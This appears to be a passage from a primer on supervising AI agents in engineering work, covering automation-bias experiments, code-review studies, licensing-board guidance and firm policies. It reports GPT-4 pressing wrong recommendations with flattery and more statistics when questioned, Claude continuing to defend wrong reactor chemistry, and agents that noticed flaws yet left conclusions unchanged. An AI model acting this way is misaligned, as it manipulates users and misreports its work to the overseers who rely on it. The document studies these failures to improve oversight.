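Ryo first checks a plot of the left and right front legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, something has already gone wrong. But the plot can look fine even when the labels are wrong. Python numbers list items from 0 and MATLAB from 1. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label can shift by one frame while the code still runs and the legs still alternate.

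If a leg completes a step every 20 frames, a one-frame shift makes two of every 20 labels wrong, one at each change between stance and swing. Few people would see that on a plot covering several steps. A made-up signal that changes at a known frame would reveal it. An agent that matches rainfall records to river levels could also misalign them by one time step, and the flood peaks would still follow the storms.

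Passi and Singh recommend that developers show supervisors a few such cues instead of a scrolling log. But someone who knows the subject has to choose the cues, and the leg plot shows that a cue that reveals one error can fail to reveal another.

### How much to say beforehand

Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory team disagreed about how detailed the instructions should be. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent's success would be weak evidence of its ability.

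In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt than with the maximal one, but the maximal prompt used more tokens and so cost more. An engineer with a job to finish has no reason to object to a prompt that contains the solution, but writing down every choice in advance takes time and requires knowing which choices matter.

### Software engineers reviewing code

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment with 29 software developers with an average of 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 faults in 12 short programs. Developers reviewed a program with no help, with a review written by GPT-4, or with a review that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote this last review themselves but presented it as automatically generated. They compared 24 code reviews from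 each condition.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults in the developer's final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code that drew comments | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted faults on average. One fault it missed was a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. Developers who started from these reviews kept most of GPT-4's comments, concentrated on the lines it had mentioned and found few of the other planted faults. They reported more issues in total, but most of the additional ones were less serious.

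Developers given an AI review, even the complete one, took about as long as those with none, because they had to read each comment and check it against the code. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. Similarly, an engineer reviewing a simulation could write down a rough answer before opening the agent's report.

Newer models find far more bugs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents in October on bugs from real projects. Human reviewers had found half of these bugs before the code was merged into the project, and the other half came to light afterwards. Claude Opus 5's top five findings included 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed, or 71.9% overall. Adding the agent's catches to the human ones gives

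50% + (50% × 64.2%) = 82.1%

The 50% for human reviewers results from how the researchers chose the bugs, so it does not measure reviewers' skill. The calculation also assumes that people who see the agent's list would still find everything they found without it. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt this, because a list of findings narrowed where developers looked. Agents did up to 25.5% worse on the researchers' internal code.

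Most software engineers do not seem to accept AI code blindly. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In a survey, *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026), most engineers rejected deploying AI-generated code without review. But many also said they consult a model before the documentation or a colleague, so their checks may repeat the model's errors.

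There is less evidence from other kinds of engineering. In *Cognitive and behavioral markers for human detection error in AI-assisted bridge inspection* (Dalilian and Nembhard, 2024), people inspected a simulated bridge by drone, either unaided or with an AI that was right 80% of the time. Their vigilance and eye movements were related to how well they did, so an inspector may need different habits when an AI is helping.

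### Automation bias in other professions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Several experiments have measured it in medicine, where researchers can compare a professional's answer with a known correct answer.

The largest effect is in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from an AI, which the researchers had made wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

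People defer to bad advice from other people too. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which inaccurate advice lowered participants' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from a person. Warning reviewers that a report came from an AI may therefore not be enough to stop them from deferring to its errors.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured a much lower rate. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The AI still improved the experts' performance overall.

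The two medical results are closer than they look. The 7% is a share of all 560 assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, while the radiologists' figures cover only cases where the suggestion was wrong. The experts must therefore have deferred to the AI more than 7% of the time when it was wrong.

Researchers often measure how far advice moves a person with the weight of advice,

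ω = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate. A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees 60% from the AI and settles on 50% has a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite a study of family doctors judging cancer risk in which the average was about 0.54. In their own experiment, a related analysis showed that the AI's figure influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's first estimate did.

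Averaging one's own estimate with the AI's is sensible when both are about equally good, but it does harm when one is badly wrong. For example, an engineer might expect an organic carbon fraction of 0.1% at the groundwater site, see the agent report 1%, and settle on 0.55%. The formula would then predict that the solvent will reach the well in about 29 years, but if the engineer's first figure was right, it will arrive in 11 years.

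Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by limiting the time experts had for half of the images. Under pressure, experts did not switch to wrong answers more often, but they relied more on the AI and the errors were larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer errors when correcting them took extra work. Rejecting a groundwater model takes much more work than changing a label, because the engineer may have to order new runs and tell the client about a delay.

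*EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Experts caught 44% of the errors overall, 29% when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Experts rarely revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's, and they did so about as often when the AI was wrong (21%) as when it was right (17%).

Some studies find little automation bias. In an identification task with AI advice, US Army cadets at West Point switched from their own answer to the AI's wrong one 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the general public, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it used experts doing tasks from their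 own field, while many of the other nine used online workers with no stake in the answer.

This is somewhat reassuring for firms whose reviewers know the work. But the radiologists were also experts on a familiar task, and nearly all the gap between inexperienced and very experienced radiologists appeared when the AI was wrong. A firm that has junior staff check agent output is relying on the people most likely to accept its mistakes.

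### When the model argues back

A reviewer can also question an AI about its answer, but the reply may make a wrong answer more convincing. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes a study by researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Warwick. They recorded 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group who tried to validate GPT-4's answers while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. (The whole study involved 244 consultants, according to Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*.)

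The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified GPT-4's replies. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically repeated it with more statistics. If the consultant persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions led to a wider mix of appeals to logic, credibility and rapport.

One of the researchers says that people end up persuaded, or worn down enough to accept the output. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence about the model's replies than about how people respond to them. Downes objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case some of GPT-4's persistence may have been reasonable. The second objection does not apply to the reactor case, because an audit later confirmed that the chemistry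 Claude kept defending was wrong.

Questioning a model can also work. *Prudent AI Integration in Technical Decision-Making* (2026) describes the electrical design of a heat pump for a house. The AI's recommendations were plausible but left out requirements of the US National Electrical Code and the manufacturer's limits. The designer found the gaps over several rounds of dialogue. A designer can check a model's answers against a published code, but the consultants had no comparable standard for choosing which clothing brand to back. The consulting study also recommends checking facts outside the chat.

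### Losing the skill to check

Checking an agent's work takes skills that engineers have traditionally learned by doing the work themselves. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Engineering judgement in the age of AI* argues that an engineer who has never checked a retaining wall by hand will struggle to spot a subtle error in an AI's design for one.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 software developers who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and understanding the library's concepts. The AI group scored 17% lower and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

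Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Those who delegated all the coding took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39%. Those who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The groups were small, and the developers chose their own approach, so those who asked questions may already have been more eager to learn.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews other trials. Across trials with a total of 1,222 participants, AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance by about 0.4 standard deviations. The decline occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In a trial with 211 participants, however, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. People who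 had it explain concepts gained the most.

These trials measure whether people learn something new over a short period. They suggest that a junior engineer who asks an agent why it chose a boundary condition will be a better reviewer than one who only forwards the result. They do not show whether experienced engineers lose skills they already have, which would take years of observation.

### Do better agents need less review?

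Some evidence supports people who expect human review to shrink. An agent that makes fewer mistakes leaves fewer for reviewers to miss, and Opus 5 found most of the bugs that human reviewers had let through. The pathologists did better with AI than without it, even though it sometimes misled them.

Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent when the work is nearly always right, though they did not measure this in their fieldwork.

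Suppose an agent gets 20 jobs in 100 wrong and the engineer catches 80% of the errors, so four wrong results reach clients. If a better agent gets only five jobs wrong and the engineer stays as alert, one wrong result reaches clients. But if months of good work by the agent have lowered the engineer's catch rate to 20%, four still do. Whether better agents need less review therefore depends on how fast the engineer's attention falls as errors become rarer.

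The experiments above cannot settle this because they made errors common. The AI was wrong on 30% of the mammograms and about a quarter of the teaching ratings, so participants had frequent reminders to stay alert. A firm could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by occasionally planting a known error in the work it sends them and removing it before delivery.

Another objection is that supervisors can be blamed for the failures of a system they could not control. Passi and Singh warn that they can become "moral crumple zones", Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people in this position. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) offers some support, reporting that after errors people lost trust mainly in the human adviser, even where an AI had visibly shaped the outcome. However, the AI in that study was correcting the adviser, whereas an engineer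 supervising an agent checks the AI's work. In addition to losing trust, licensed engineers can be held legally accountable for work they seal.

Passi and Singh therefore want developers and employers to share the work of oversight. They recommend that developers explain what each control does, show information that suits the task and the user's expertise, and let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Before adopting an agent, employers should secure access to logs and the right to an independent review. They should also decide in advance what counts as an incident, including cases where the method was wrong, as in the fly analysis. They should name who can stop an agent, withdraw its access or order a rerun, and give those people the training and time to do it.

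No study in the primer tests whether these measures catch more errors. Protecting reviewers' time has some experimental support, since the developers in Tufano and colleagues' study were no faster even when given a complete and correct list of faults.

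## Rules from licensing boards and professional societies

Licensing boards and professional societies agree that an engineer who signs AI-assisted work is fully responsible for it. They differ on what the engineer must check, what records to keep and when to tell the client. Most of their guidance treats AI as software that an engineer operates, not as an agent that makes technical choices. It calls for review but seldom describes a review that would catch a silent failure.

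### Which texts are binding

In the United States, state boards license engineers and can discipline them. NCEES, the national council of these boards, adopted the position statement *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* in 2025. The Idaho Board of Licensure of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors circulated it in January 2026, citing a national rise in AI-generated plans and technical analyses. The board told licensees that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule.

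NCEES urges state boards to write their own guidelines or rules. In its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), North Carolina's board applies its binding rule on responsible charge to AI. That rule assumes people do the work. Eben writes in *Law* that, until May 2024, a licensee could exercise responsible charge only over employees.

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors concluded in its *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) that its existing rules cover AI adequately.

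Canada's provincial regulators also build on existing duties. Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) explains how British Columbia's bylaws on checking, supervision, records and independent review apply to AI. Professional Engineers Ontario adopted the same text as a guideline, as it announced in *Engineering Dimensions Fall 2025* (2025). It told engineers to follow Ontario's statutes instead of British Columbia's, so the British Columbia bylaws behind the advice don't apply to them.

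Alberta's regulator, APEGA, gives general advice in its practice notice *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). In Newfoundland and Labrador, engineers could face discipline if they ignore the *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from the provincial regulator, PEGNL. If a complaint involves AI, PEGNL's complaints committee will consider how the engineer verified the work.

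The strictest rules apply to surveyors. The requirements in *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) have bound members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) worldwide since 9 March 2026. They cover any AI output with a material impact on the service, such as a summary of documents that a surveyor relies on in a report. RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases and expects judges to do the same. Ward (2026) notes in *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* that the requirements contain no technical detail.

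Other societies have published principles or advice:

- The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in July 2024 that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's judgement. ASCE (2024) does not describe how to check AI's work.
- NSPE wants people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety to meet the standards of engineering licensure. This is mainly about building and running AI, not about using it to write a report.
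- Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) recommends stricter controls as the risk of the task increases.
- In Britain, the Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Statement of Ethical Principles* (2026) carries an explicit notice that its principles are not rules.
- Engineers Australia (2024) called for the development of codes of conduct for professional practice.
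- Engineering New Zealand's *AI in professional practice* recommends treating general-purpose AI as an assistant, not a decision-maker.

### Competence, records and disclosure

Several regulators tell engineers not to use AI to work outside their field. North Carolina and Texas limit its use to projects for which the licensee already has the necessary education or experience. A licensee in either state who lacks that background therefore may not use AQUAH, the river-basin agent advertised as requiring no domain expertise, to take on a river-basin project. The newcomer who built the reactor model could not have sold a similar model as licensed engineering work in either state.

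Engineers also need to understand the tool. PEGNL expects them to read the documentation, decide whether the tool suits the task and take training if necessary. RICS requires basic knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, including the risks of error and bias.

Engineers and Geoscientists BC has the strictest rule. It says that engineers should not rely on AI output in projects with safety or environmental risks unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind it. A more practical reading of this rule is that engineers must understand the method an agent used, including its equations, data and assumptions. A literal reading would rule out large language models, because nobody can fully trace why one gives a particular answer.

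The texts differ more on records, disclosure and client data:

| Text | Records | Telling the client | Client data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES statement | Methods, data sources and assumptions | No stated duty | Protect privacy and security |
| North Carolina | Inputs, outputs, processing methods and validation | No stated duty | Enter only verified data and keep it secure |
| Engineers and Geoscientists BC | Tool version, test cases, inputs and outputs, for at least 10 years | No explicit duty, but consider sharing the risks | Consider who could own, see or train on it |
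| PEGNL | Tool version, AI's role, sources and validation steps | Required when AI materially influences the work | Manage privacy and security risks |
| Pullinger and Rowlands (RICS) | Register of AI systems and a written decision on whether each output is reliable | Required in writing before use | Upload confidential data only with written consent |

None of these lists explicitly mentions the log of an agent's plans, tool calls and results. North Carolina's "processing methods" could include it. British Columbia asks engineers to document AI-generated results as fully as if they had done the research or calculations themselves, which also suggests keeping the log. The log matters because agents in Fei and colleagues' trial often found a critical flaw but left their conclusion unchanged.

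The ten-year minimum may also be too short. In the groundwater example, the solvent could reach the well in about 11 years. If the project ended soon after the survey, the firm could lawfully destroy the records a year before anyone needed them.

Disclosure gives the client a chance to object or ask for extra checks, but it doesn't help anyone find a wrong number. Australia's employment department, for example, complained that nobody had told it about AI's part in Deloitte's citation errors. The RICS standard would have required a firm to state in advance which parts of the work would involve AI and whether the client could opt out.

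Agents make consent harder to define. A chatbot receives what the user types or uploads, but an agent may open project files by itself and put details from them into web searches. An engineer who asks a client for permission should therefore say which files the agent can open and which outside services it can contact.

### An engineer who used AI for a report and a design

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an ethics opinion numbered Case 24-2, applies these duties in the most detail. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review writes such opinions about unnamed engineers. They are not legal advice, according to NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases*, but they show how the society interprets its code of ethics.

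Engineer A was an experienced environmental engineer with strong technical skills but less confidence in writing. A client wanted a report on an emerging groundwater contaminant, including an analysis of monitoring data from a site that Engineer A had observed for over a year. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's reports had retired.

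Engineer A put the client's information into a new open-source AI program and refined the prompts until it produced a draft report. Engineer A then checked key facts against journal articles, used a search engine to look for copied phrases, changed some wording, sealed the draft and sent it to the client. Engineer A also used AI-assisted drafting tools to produce the preliminary plans, gave them only a cursory review and adjusted some elements to suit the site. The client did not know that Engineer A had used AI.

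The client found the report satisfactory, though it read as if two people had written it. The plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The board reached three conclusions:

1. The use of AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but did not get permission to share the client's private information or include the necessary technical citations.
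2. The use of AI for the plans was not wrong in itself. Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge before sealing them.
3. Engineer A had no duty to disclose the AI unless the contract required it. Engineers should consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

The board compares an AI program to an engineering intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints, challenge the program's recommendations, and understand the results before accepting them. The board also cites earlier opinions, two of them about design software. In a 1990 case, it allowed engineers to seal documents prepared with computer-aided design software. In a 1998 case, it decided that an engineer without the relevant experience could not ethically offer design services using a CD-ROM whose advertisement read, "never designed a highway before? No problem."

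Some of the reasoning in Case 24-2 is unclear, because the board treats entering data into an open-source program as nearly the same as making the data public. "Open-source" describes the licence on the program's code, not where the data go. An engineer can run some open-source models on an office computer without sending data anywhere, while a closed commercial service receives whatever the user uploads.

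The board is also inconsistent about disclosure. In its discussion, it writes that AI shaped both documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to give credit for engineering work, but it then concludes that there is no duty to disclose.

The board quotes NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which excludes an engineer who only reviews documents after others have prepared them. The largest difficulty is that the board still accepts Engineer A's review of the finished report text as "direction and control". It may have done so because the AI text mostly described known facts about a contaminant, while the plans contained new engineering decisions. But the board emphasises how thorough each review was. If thoroughness is enough, the board would accept a careful check of finished plans, even though the definition rules out review alone.

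The case also does not test whether a thorough review catches hidden errors, because the board assumes the AI's report text had none. The errors in the plans were visible enough for the client to spot.

### What would change if an agent had done the work

The client praised the polished introduction but wanted edits to the section on monitoring data, which suggests that Engineer A wrote the data section without AI. An agent could also have done the analysis.

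Suppose the site's yearly average for the contaminant must stay below 5 micrograms per litre. One well gives four readings: 6, 8 and two results below the laboratory's detection limit, which is also 5. The agent has to choose a number for the two results below the limit:

| Value used for the two low results | Yearly average | Below 5? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | Yes |
| 2.5 (half the limit) | 4.75 | Yes |
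| 5 (the limit itself) | 6 | No |

If the agent uses zero and reports an average of 3.5, Engineer A's original checks would not reveal that choice. The facts about the contaminant would match the journal articles, and the search engine would find no copied phrases. To find it, Engineer A would have to look at how the agent handled the data.

The analysis would then contain engineering decisions, as the plans did, so the board's reasons for accepting the report would no longer be enough. NSPE's definition requires the engineer to make engineering decisions personally or to have supervisory direction and control over the "others" who make them. The board does not say whether software can count as one of these others. If it can't, Engineer A would have to decide how to treat the low readings. If it can, Engineer A would still have to direct the agent during the work. In either case, prompting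 the agent at the start and reviewing its work at the end would not satisfy the definition.

The agent could stop at such choices and ask the engineer. North Carolina's rule leads to the same arrangement because it requires the licensee to have authority over work in progress as well as the final product. If an agent runs from request to report without stopping, the engineer has no work in progress to change or reject.

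The other two issues would change as well. An agent would probably supply the citations that the board said were missing, but Engineer A would need to open the sources to check whether they supported the claims. Engineer A would also have a stronger reason to tell the client, because the agent's role would clearly be significant, but would still have no duty to do so under the board's third conclusion.

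### The case for holding the signer responsible

A licensing board cannot discipline software, and ASCE gives AI's lack of accountability as a reason to keep engineers in charge. If engineers could blame their software, a client or neighbour harmed by a bad design might have nobody to hold responsible. PEGNL expressly rules out blaming software as a defence in disciplinary proceedings.

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) 101* (Longo, Shannon and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Ontario Society of Professional Engineers, gives the example of a city that uses AI to process building permits. If the system misses a safety problem, responsibility could fall on the vendor, the city or the plan examiner. Treating the system's decisions as recommendations for a person to approve makes it clear who is accountable. Longo and colleagues acknowledge that the city can then automate less of the work.

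Responsibility also gives the engineer a reason to check. The engineer knows the job and can choose tests that suit it, whereas a board's fixed list would cover only the errors the board expected. The stage gates in the reactor study had this weakness. A general duty also lasts longer than instructions for a particular program; engineering boards, for example, did not need a new theory of responsibility for computer-aided design.

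Clients also benefit when a professional is accountable for the work. Sawhney, Storey and Bagust, in *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors professional judgement*, argue that a client pays for a named professional's opinion instead of running the model because the professional accepts responsibility for it. They work for RICS and are defending its standard, but the argument applies equally to engineers. They add that accountability becomes more urgent when an agent takes the next step in a workflow by itself.

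NCEES may adopt a definition of a seal that is closer to this view. Its *Motions to be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes a proposal to define a seal as representing that the professional "is in responsible control of the sealed document". Under that definition, an engineer who sealed an agent's report without directing the work would be making a false statement, even if every number in the report were right.

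These are good reasons to keep the rule. But making an engineer responsible determines who must answer for an error once someone has found it. It helps prevent errors only if the engineer can spot them, and experts checking AI output in their own fields have missed many.

### Would the required review find a wrong carbon fraction?

Suppose the agent in the groundwater job takes its 1% carbon fraction from a topsoil survey, so the model predicts 47 years instead of 11. The table shows whether checks from six of the texts would catch this error.

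| Check | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Texas: review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted principles | The error could pass, since the method is standard and 1% is plausible for topsoil |
| North Carolina: be able to reproduce the output without AI | The error would pass, since a hand calculation with 1% also gives 47 years |
| North Carolina: oversee all data inputs | The engineer would find the error by asking where the 1% came from |
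| Engineers and Geoscientists BC: run test cases and record the results | The error would pass, since the program solves the equation correctly |
| PEGNL: assess the quality of sources the AI retrieved | The engineer might approve a reputable survey without noticing the depth |
| Pullinger and Rowlands: list assumptions and concerns in writing | The reviewer would find the error only by questioning the carbon fraction |
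| Engineers Europe: validate high-risk work | A soil sample from the aquifer would expose the error |

Checks on the calculation miss an error in the inputs because the calculation itself is right. North Carolina's guidelines require licensees to be able to reproduce the output, but this is also a check on the calculation, and an engineer could comply without actually reproducing anything. The same guidelines offer more protection by requiring complete oversight of data inputs. If an agent finds its own values online, the engineer would have to look at those values to meet this requirement.

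Engineers Europe makes the clearest distinction between verification and validation. It tells all teams to do both, but reserves formal verification and validation for high-risk tasks. It classes preliminary analysis as medium risk, which means a competent engineer checks the output against known data, calculations or standards. But an agent can carry a number from a preliminary search into a final design in one run. The carbon fraction could therefore be checked only as part of a medium-risk task and later determine whether people have safe drinking water. It would be better to judge the risk by how the project will eventually use the value.

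PEGNL requires independent verification by "traditional methods or professional judgment", so an engineer could rely on judgement alone and never repeat a calculation or take a measurement.

PEGNL's examples don't cover the hard case, in which an engineer reviews the work but misses the error. PEGNL approves of using AI to optimise a structural design if the engineer then checks the result manually against codes and practice standards. It also approves of using AI to assess geotechnical risk, with documented validation, and to revise preliminary reports that the engineer then edits. Its examples of inappropriate use are AI-only seismic analysis without professional oversight, unverified drawings submitted as final work, and unqualified operators running AI in place of a professional.

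Longo and colleagues describe a more specific review. In their example, an AI system predicts the remaining fatigue life of a bridge's steel members. The engineer finds out which bridge types, loads and climates the training data cover, checks the predictions against known inspection results, which the AI did not produce, and states the remaining life as a range. Their report is advice from a member society, so engineers have no duty to follow it.

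### Agents are not calculators

APEGA tells engineers to treat AI results the same way as results from software, calculators or lookup tables. The comparison is a useful reminder to check the results, but a poor guide to how much testing is enough. Unlike a calculator, an AI agent can give different results for the same input and can choose which calculations to run.

British Columbia's advisory recommends trying AI on a range of test cases, and PEGNL recommends problems with known answers. These tests can reveal a poor tool, but passing them is weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If an agent gets a certain type of problem right 80% of the time, its chance of passing three such tests is

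0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

About half the time, an engineer who ran three tests would see a perfect score from an agent that fails one job in five.

The British Columbia advisory distinguishes "static" AI systems, which are locked after training and give the same output for the same input, from "dynamic" systems, which keep learning. It suggests that engineers may need to validate a dynamic system's output with each use. A typical agent fits neither description, because its model may be fixed but its answers can still vary. The model generates text partly at random, and the web pages it finds change. The advisory separately warns that some AI systems give different outputs for identical inputs. An engineer should therefore check an agent's output on every job, even if the developer has not changed the model.

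When AI produces many outputs, RICS accepts that checking every one is usually unnecessary, but it requires regular checks of random samples. It does not set a sample size. If 2% of several thousand automated defect reports are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a one in three chance of including a wrong report. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 150, and the surveyor would still have to recognise the error. Random sampling is a sensible way to monitor repetitive work, but it is a poor substitute for checking an input that a design depends on.

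Enforcement has a similar gap. The regulators in Alberta and in Newfoundland and Labrador describe how they will handle complaints about AI, but someone must notice a problem before complaining. A silent failure may go unnoticed until monitoring wells show contamination or a structure cracks. A board could look for unreported errors by auditing a random sample of sealed AI-assisted projects.

Boards could also require more of reviewers without prescribing a method for every discipline. For example, engineers could have to identify each input or assumption that could change the conclusion, and record its source and how someone checked it without relying on the agent. North Carolina's oversight of inputs and PEGNL's source records are already close to this. Boards would need to add a check against outside evidence, such as a soil sample, a published solution or a colleague's separate reading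 of the client's request.

Professional bodies have begun to consider agents. Engineers Canada's *Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Data Science* (2026) raises the possibility that "non-humans may be engaged in the practice of engineering" and says the central challenge is keeping humans accountable. NSPE's *AI and the Licensed Engineer* (2026), the description of an October webinar, lists "agentic AI" among the subjects of a working group that is consulting engineering firms, insurers and lawyers. The group is still developing its guidance.

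## How firms and agencies arrange review, and what it costs

Engineering firms and government agencies have begun to write their own rules for AI-assisted work. These rules typically require a person to review the output, but published accounts rarely include how long the review takes or how many errors it catches. Both figures matter because delegating a job can take longer than doing it by hand.

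### What firms allow

JNP Group, a British engineering consultancy, sorts its uses of AI by type of task. JNP Group's *AI Assurance Statement*, dated June 2026, gives these lists:

| Staff may use AI for | Staff may not use AI for |
|---|---|
| Drafting and formatting documents | Final engineering calculations or safety-critical outputs |
| Summarising meetings and notes | Design decisions or technical interpretations |
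| Internal research and finding stored knowledge | Sealed, certified or regulatory deliverables |
| Repetitive administrative tasks | Replacing professional judgement |
| Coding and building internal tools | Uploading sensitive client data to public AI tools |

An error in work from the left column can still affect work in the right column. In the groundwater job, using AI to look up organic carbon values counts as research, but a wrong value would go straight into the final calculation, even one done by hand. Similarly, a spreadsheet coded with AI's help counts as an internal tool, but that changes once somebody uses it for a final calculation.

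JNP Group's review rule covers this gap better than its lists do, because reviewers must confirm that references and assumptions are correct. The firm also restricts agents' access and keeps a person overseeing "all significant actions". That wording suits an agent that sends emails or deletes files, but choosing a carbon fraction may not look like an action, since the agent only writes a number in an input file.

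NCSEA, the US council of structural engineers' associations, offers a sample policy for firms to adapt, and warns that the part on AI platforms is "not plug and play". Some firms it spoke with had rules ranging from a complete ban to strong encouragement, and others had no policy. Without clear rules, staff often turn to personal chatbot accounts, which can expose confidential data.

NCSEA suggests using AI to help interpret building codes, but JNP Group does not allow AI to make technical interpretations. A workable compromise would be for AI to find the relevant clause and for an engineer to read it in the edition that applies to the project.

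Guidance from the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC), a trade association, has shifted its focus from AI tools to the work they produce. ACEC's *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024) suggested that firms approve software in advance and make senior staff responsible for oversight. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026) goes further and recommends that a person review AI-generated engineering work before it influences a project decision.

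If a consultant reviews the groundwater model only when the final report is ready, the client may already have drilled monitoring wells at sites chosen using the model. An earlier review would serve as a stage gate, so that drilling would wait until the model had been checked. The institute also recommends that firms list the activities that always need professional review and update their quality procedures to cover AI.

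These recommendations draw on published literature and interviews with 21 people from engineering firms, public clients, technology vendors, insurers, law firms, licensing bodies and AI consultancies. The institute chose the interviewees for their experience, so their agreement does not show how many firms follow these practices. The institute also did not test whether the practices catch errors.

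### Records, contracts and insurance

The people interviewed by the ACEC Research Institute wanted firms to record how engineers reviewed AI output, which assumptions they accepted or rejected, and how they reached their decisions. The interviewees generally saw no need to document every exchange with an AI.

That is a sensible limit on what engineers write by hand, but a firm should also keep the agent's own log. Software can save the log automatically, and it may include flaws that are missing from the report.

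The American Institute of Architects offers design firms a more formal system, the *Sample Firm AI Policy*. It comes in a short version and a detailed one, which adds a table of responsibilities, guidance on telling clients about AI use, and a log of that use.

Some infrastructure owners now include AI clauses in engineering contracts, according to the ACEC Research Institute. These may require firms to disclose AI use or get approval for it, or may restrict it on sensitive projects. Most of the clients the institute interviewed had little interest in whether a firm used AI, including one public owner who said, "I care whether the answer is right."

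AIA tells firms to have their professional liability insurer review an AI policy before they adopt it, and the ACEC Research Institute recommends reassessing insurance coverage as AI use grows. A firm could ask its insurer in writing whether its insurance covers an error that an agent introduced and a licensed engineer missed, and what evidence of review the insurer would want after a claim.

Legal and insurance professionals told the institute that liability comes from a failure to take reasonable care, not from AI itself. That standard could eventually count against firms that avoid AI, and the institute expects that they may have to explain why they did not use an AI-assisted review. If a cheap checker would have found a wrong load in seconds, a client's lawyer could ask why nobody ran it.

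### How often users follow up

Usage data from academic scientists give some idea of how often people question AI output. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists in seven fields, including engineering. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more scientific expertise.

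Scientists may have checked some of the two thirds of answers that drew no follow-up, by opening the cited paper or repeating a calculation without telling ChatGPT. But some of the follow-ups were not checks, since a request for clearer wording also counts as one. OpenAI employs or pays all three researchers.
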